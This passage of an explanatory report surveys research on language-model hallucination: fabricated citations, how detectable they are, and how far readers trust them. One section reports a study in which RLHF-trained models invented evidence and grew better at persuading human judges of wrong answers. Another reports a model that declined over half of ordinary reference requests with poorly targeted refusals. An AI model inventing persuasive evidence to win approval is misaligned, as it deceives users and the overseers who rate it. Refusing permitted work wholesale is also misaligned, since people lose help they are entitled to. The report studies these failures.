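| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
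| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

Larger models in the same family had lower average rates, as they did on FActScore. Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking, but it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with law or Opus 4.5 with programming. These results date from early 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

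The rates are far higher than the 1% on LongFact, partly because the standard is stricter. A true claim fails if the cited source does not contain it, so many of these failures are not fabrications in the sense used for short answers. On research questions, Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong source for only 7% of claims, but 29.5% of its claims included details the source did not support.

Reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the low reasoning setting, but did not improve steadily at higher settings. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally well overall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that two earlier open reasoning models were less accurate in long answers than comparable models without reasoning. QwQ-32B gave more detail than its comparison model, but its accuracy was 38%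 rather than 51%. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate even though it gave less detail, so longer answers cannot explain both results.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation in the subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. They found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later, which is direct evidence that some errors carry over. But the follow-up questions also differ from the opening ones, and that alone could change the rate. In programming, for example, the rate fell as conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

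Models declined to answer much more often when Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things than they did in the long conversations. They were also more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that slight familiarity with a subject encourages models to guess, in line with Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude.

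## Invented references, and whether readers can spot a fabrication

The harm a fabrication does depends on whether anyone believes it, and scores such as the fill rate don't measure that. Scholarly references are a good case for studying this, because researchers can check whether each work exists and have tested several generations of models. In *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, for example, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent paper called "Clomipramine and migraine revisited" in the journal *Cephalalgia* and summarised its supposed results in 39 patients. The identifier it gave for the paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, belongs to an article that isn't about headaches.

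### Invented works and real works with wrong details

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for all 636 works the models cited. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4 also invented fewer in total, 74 compared with 121, although it listed almost twice as many references. About 20% of each model's references cited a real work but contained a serious error, such as a wrong date or page number. The share that cited a real work without a serious error was 26% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for GPT-4.

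In another early experiment, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT and Google's Bard could reproduce the results of systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question (*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, 2024). The share of invented references ranged from 20% to 91% across experiments from 2023 to 2025, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

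The topic accounts for some of this variation. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on three psychiatric disorders. Naser (2026) reports in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that, in that test, the model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

The largest recent test gave models less freedom to choose what to cite. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as real if the paper existed, whether or not it supported the passage.

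| Model | Invented work | Real work (derived) | Real work, every detail correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 98.4% | at most 1.6% | 0% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 84% to 87% | 19.9% | under 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% to 22% (derived) | 78% to 87% | 54.6% | under 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% to 24% (derived) | 76% to 87% | 48.1% | under 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 38% | at most 38% | 52.1% |
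| All 26 models | 55.4% | 43% | 14.9% | 1.7% |

Across all 26 models, 97% of the replies that did not name a real work named an invented one. Only Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 15% of requests, had a much lower rate. The other models could reduce their inventions mainly through knowledge of more papers, which larger models had. Meta's Llama 4 Scout named a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of replies, compared with 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

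Opus 4.8 invented fewer references than Opus 4.6 by declining far more often. For every 100 requests, it supplied 3 to 12 fewer invented works but also at least 40 fewer real ones. When it did answer, it still invented the work 21% of the time, so its refusals seem poorly targeted. The comparison is rough because some models received more of the passages than others.

Naming a real paper and describing it correctly are also separate abilities. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, but Sonnet listed the authors correctly in 29% of those references, compared with 79% for Opus. When the list was wrong, the models usually got the first author right and made up the others.

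The five models released in 2026 still invented 35% of the works they were asked for, almost twice GPT-4's rate in 2023. GPT-4 could choose well-known works on broad topics, whereas the newer models had to fill a specific gap, so the higher rate doesn't mean that models have got worse. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the ordinary version of ChatGPT invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) when asked questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

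AI tools can still invent references when they have access to search. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Perplexity, which is built around web search, returned some invented references, as did every other AI tool except OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence, a medical tool, may retrieve references from existing collections instead of generating them. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and found that even real sources did not always support the claims attached to them.

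### Are a better model's fabrications more convincing?

A more capable model might make up references that are harder to recognise as fake, by naming real authors and journals or by fitting the surrounding text more closely. Researchers have measured parts of this, but few studies compare weaker and stronger models.

In 2023, invented references already commonly had real journal names and correct formatting. In Walters and Wilder's study, 98% of the articles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented were attributed to real journals, and the formatting errors were similar in kind to those in references to real works. Newer models therefore have little room to become more convincing in this respect. When the models invented book chapters, GPT-3.5 also invented the book in about four of seven cases, and GPT-4 in about three of 16. This fits the idea that better models produce more plausible fabrications,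 but the numbers are tiny.

Many invented references also name real researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in suspected fabricated references on the preprint server arXiv were only 22% less likely than other cited authors to match a real publication profile. Those who matched had 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A familiar name could make a false reference more believable, but the study doesn't show whether newer models use such names more often.

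All the works cited in the 2023 reviews, real or invented, were at least broadly relevant to the topic, so readers couldn't easily use relevance to spot the invented ones. This finding doesn't show how well an invented title fits the sentence that cites it, or whether more capable models invent titles that fit better.

Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields. He then trained a classifier to tell real references from fabricated ones using only features of their text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. He tested it on each model's references after training it on those from the other nine.

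| Comparison | References without a real match | Classifier score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini (newer) | 16.7% → 9.3% | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 19.2% → 22.8% | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick (larger) | 18.0% → 11.8% | 0.88 → 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5 mini (larger) | 17.8% → 9.3% | 0.76 → 0.89 |

The newer model's fabrications were harder to detect in both families, but model size had opposite effects in the two. Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than its predecessor, and its detection score was much lower.

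The rates above use Naser's lenient standard for a match. His headline figures, from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Haiku 4.5, use a stricter standard that counts many real papers with garbled details as hallucinations. When he had another model check 75 of the borderline cases on the web, 71 were real. He trained the classifier on the strict labels, so its score partly reflects how well it recognises garbled references to real papers. The score also doesn't directly measure how well human readers spot fabrications, since they may notice different clues.

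In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had encountered hallucinations said that poor content quality was the main sign. This sign could become less helpful as models improve, because a model that writes equally well when it is wrong would not show it.

Fabrications can also become harder to find simply because they are rarer, even if each one is as easy to expose as before. Suppose a reader checks two references chosen at random from a long list. If 55% of the list is invented, the reader has an 80% chance of finding at least one fabrication. At 18% the chance is 33%, and at 7% it is 14%. A reader who finds nothing wrong may then trust the rest of the list.

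### Readers' confidence and the model's own

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

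Readers given the models' default explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own confidence was a better guide on the same questions (0.75 to 0.78), so the models had information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

When the researchers then varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave the answer and a level of certainty. A model that writes more fluently and at greater length could therefore gain trust without being more accurate.

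Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by selecting the responses where the two agreed. Readers' judgement improved on those responses, so wording that accurately reflects a model's uncertainty can help even people who don't know the subject.

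Readers in the experiment judged answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini about equally well, so it does not show that more capable models are harder to judge. The comparison is weak, however, because the types of question differed. Most readers also lacked specialist knowledge, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. The 2024 *Nature* study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM also found that people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard.

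### Does training on human approval make errors more persuasive?

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict which replies people will approve of, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, the training may reward the model for sounding right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small open models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the replies, giving them the passage and three minutes per reply. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it with their own tests.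 To imitate such checks in training, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

The next table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
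| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the person judging the reply cited them as a reason to agree. The trained version's arguments were also more consistent, while the untrained version's sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other.

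*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its main way to earn more reward was to sound convincing.

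For one of the two reading setups, they repeated the training with full passages and a newer base model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had shown no improvement. When they trained the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. Shortened passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but they may not fully explain why its accuracy fell as its reward rose.

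Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other reading setup or the programming one. They report that the original researchers saw limited information as part of a realistic design, since people who rate replies rarely have time to check everything. The original study is still good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect and how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

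### Invented references in published papers

Authors would normally remove an invented reference if they noticed it, so audits of published papers mostly count the ones they missed. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They treated the share of references without a match before ChatGPT as ordinary error and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, this excess ranged from 0.2% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.9% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

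Later checks removed few of the invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which is not designed to check references. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR and found 50 with invented references that reviewers had not flagged. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an analysis of 100 false references from papers at another conference, NeurIPS 2025, found that 66 were to wholly invented works.

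These figures don't show that the fabricated references would have fooled someone who checked them. Many authors and reviewers may never have looked them up, and a search for the title would have exposed most of the wholly invented ones.

### Fewer fabrications, but more of them believed

The number of falsehoods people accept depends on how many answers they request, how often the model is wrong and how often they believe a wrong answer:

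**accepted falsehoods = answers × overall wrong-answer rate × share of wrong answers accepted**

Readers can accept fewer invented references from a newer model even if they are twice as likely to believe each one. Suppose an older model invents 500 of 1,000 references and readers accept 40% of the inventions, or 200. If a newer model invents 150 of 1,000 and readers accept 80% of those, they accept 120.

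Suppose instead that the older model had invented only 200 references and readers had believed the same 40%, or 80 of them. Replacing it with the newer model would then raise the number of invented references that readers believe from 80 to 120.

Readers accept fewer falsehoods only if errors fall by a larger factor than acceptance rises. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, acceptance rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 while accuracy barely changed, so people accepted more falsehoods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the share of invented references fell by a factor of three. Even if GPT-4's inventions had been 1.6 times as likely to be believed, readers would have accepted only about half as many per 100 references. Haiku 4.5 could be worse than Haiku 3.5 on both errors and acceptance, if its fabrications are as hard for human readers to recognise as they were for Naser's classifier.

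No study described here measured both factors for the same references across generations of models, so the net effect is unknown. The growing number of invented references in published papers doesn't show the net effect either, because researchers also used language models more. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, and suggest that tools that compile references automatically contributed to the rise.

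Readers can also lower the acceptance rate by checking whether a second model suggests the same title. In Naser's tests, a title that only one model suggested matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for a title that two models suggested. Searching for the title is even more reliable. It takes much longer to discover that a real paper does not support the claim attached to it, and an audit that only checks whether works exist cannot detect that error.
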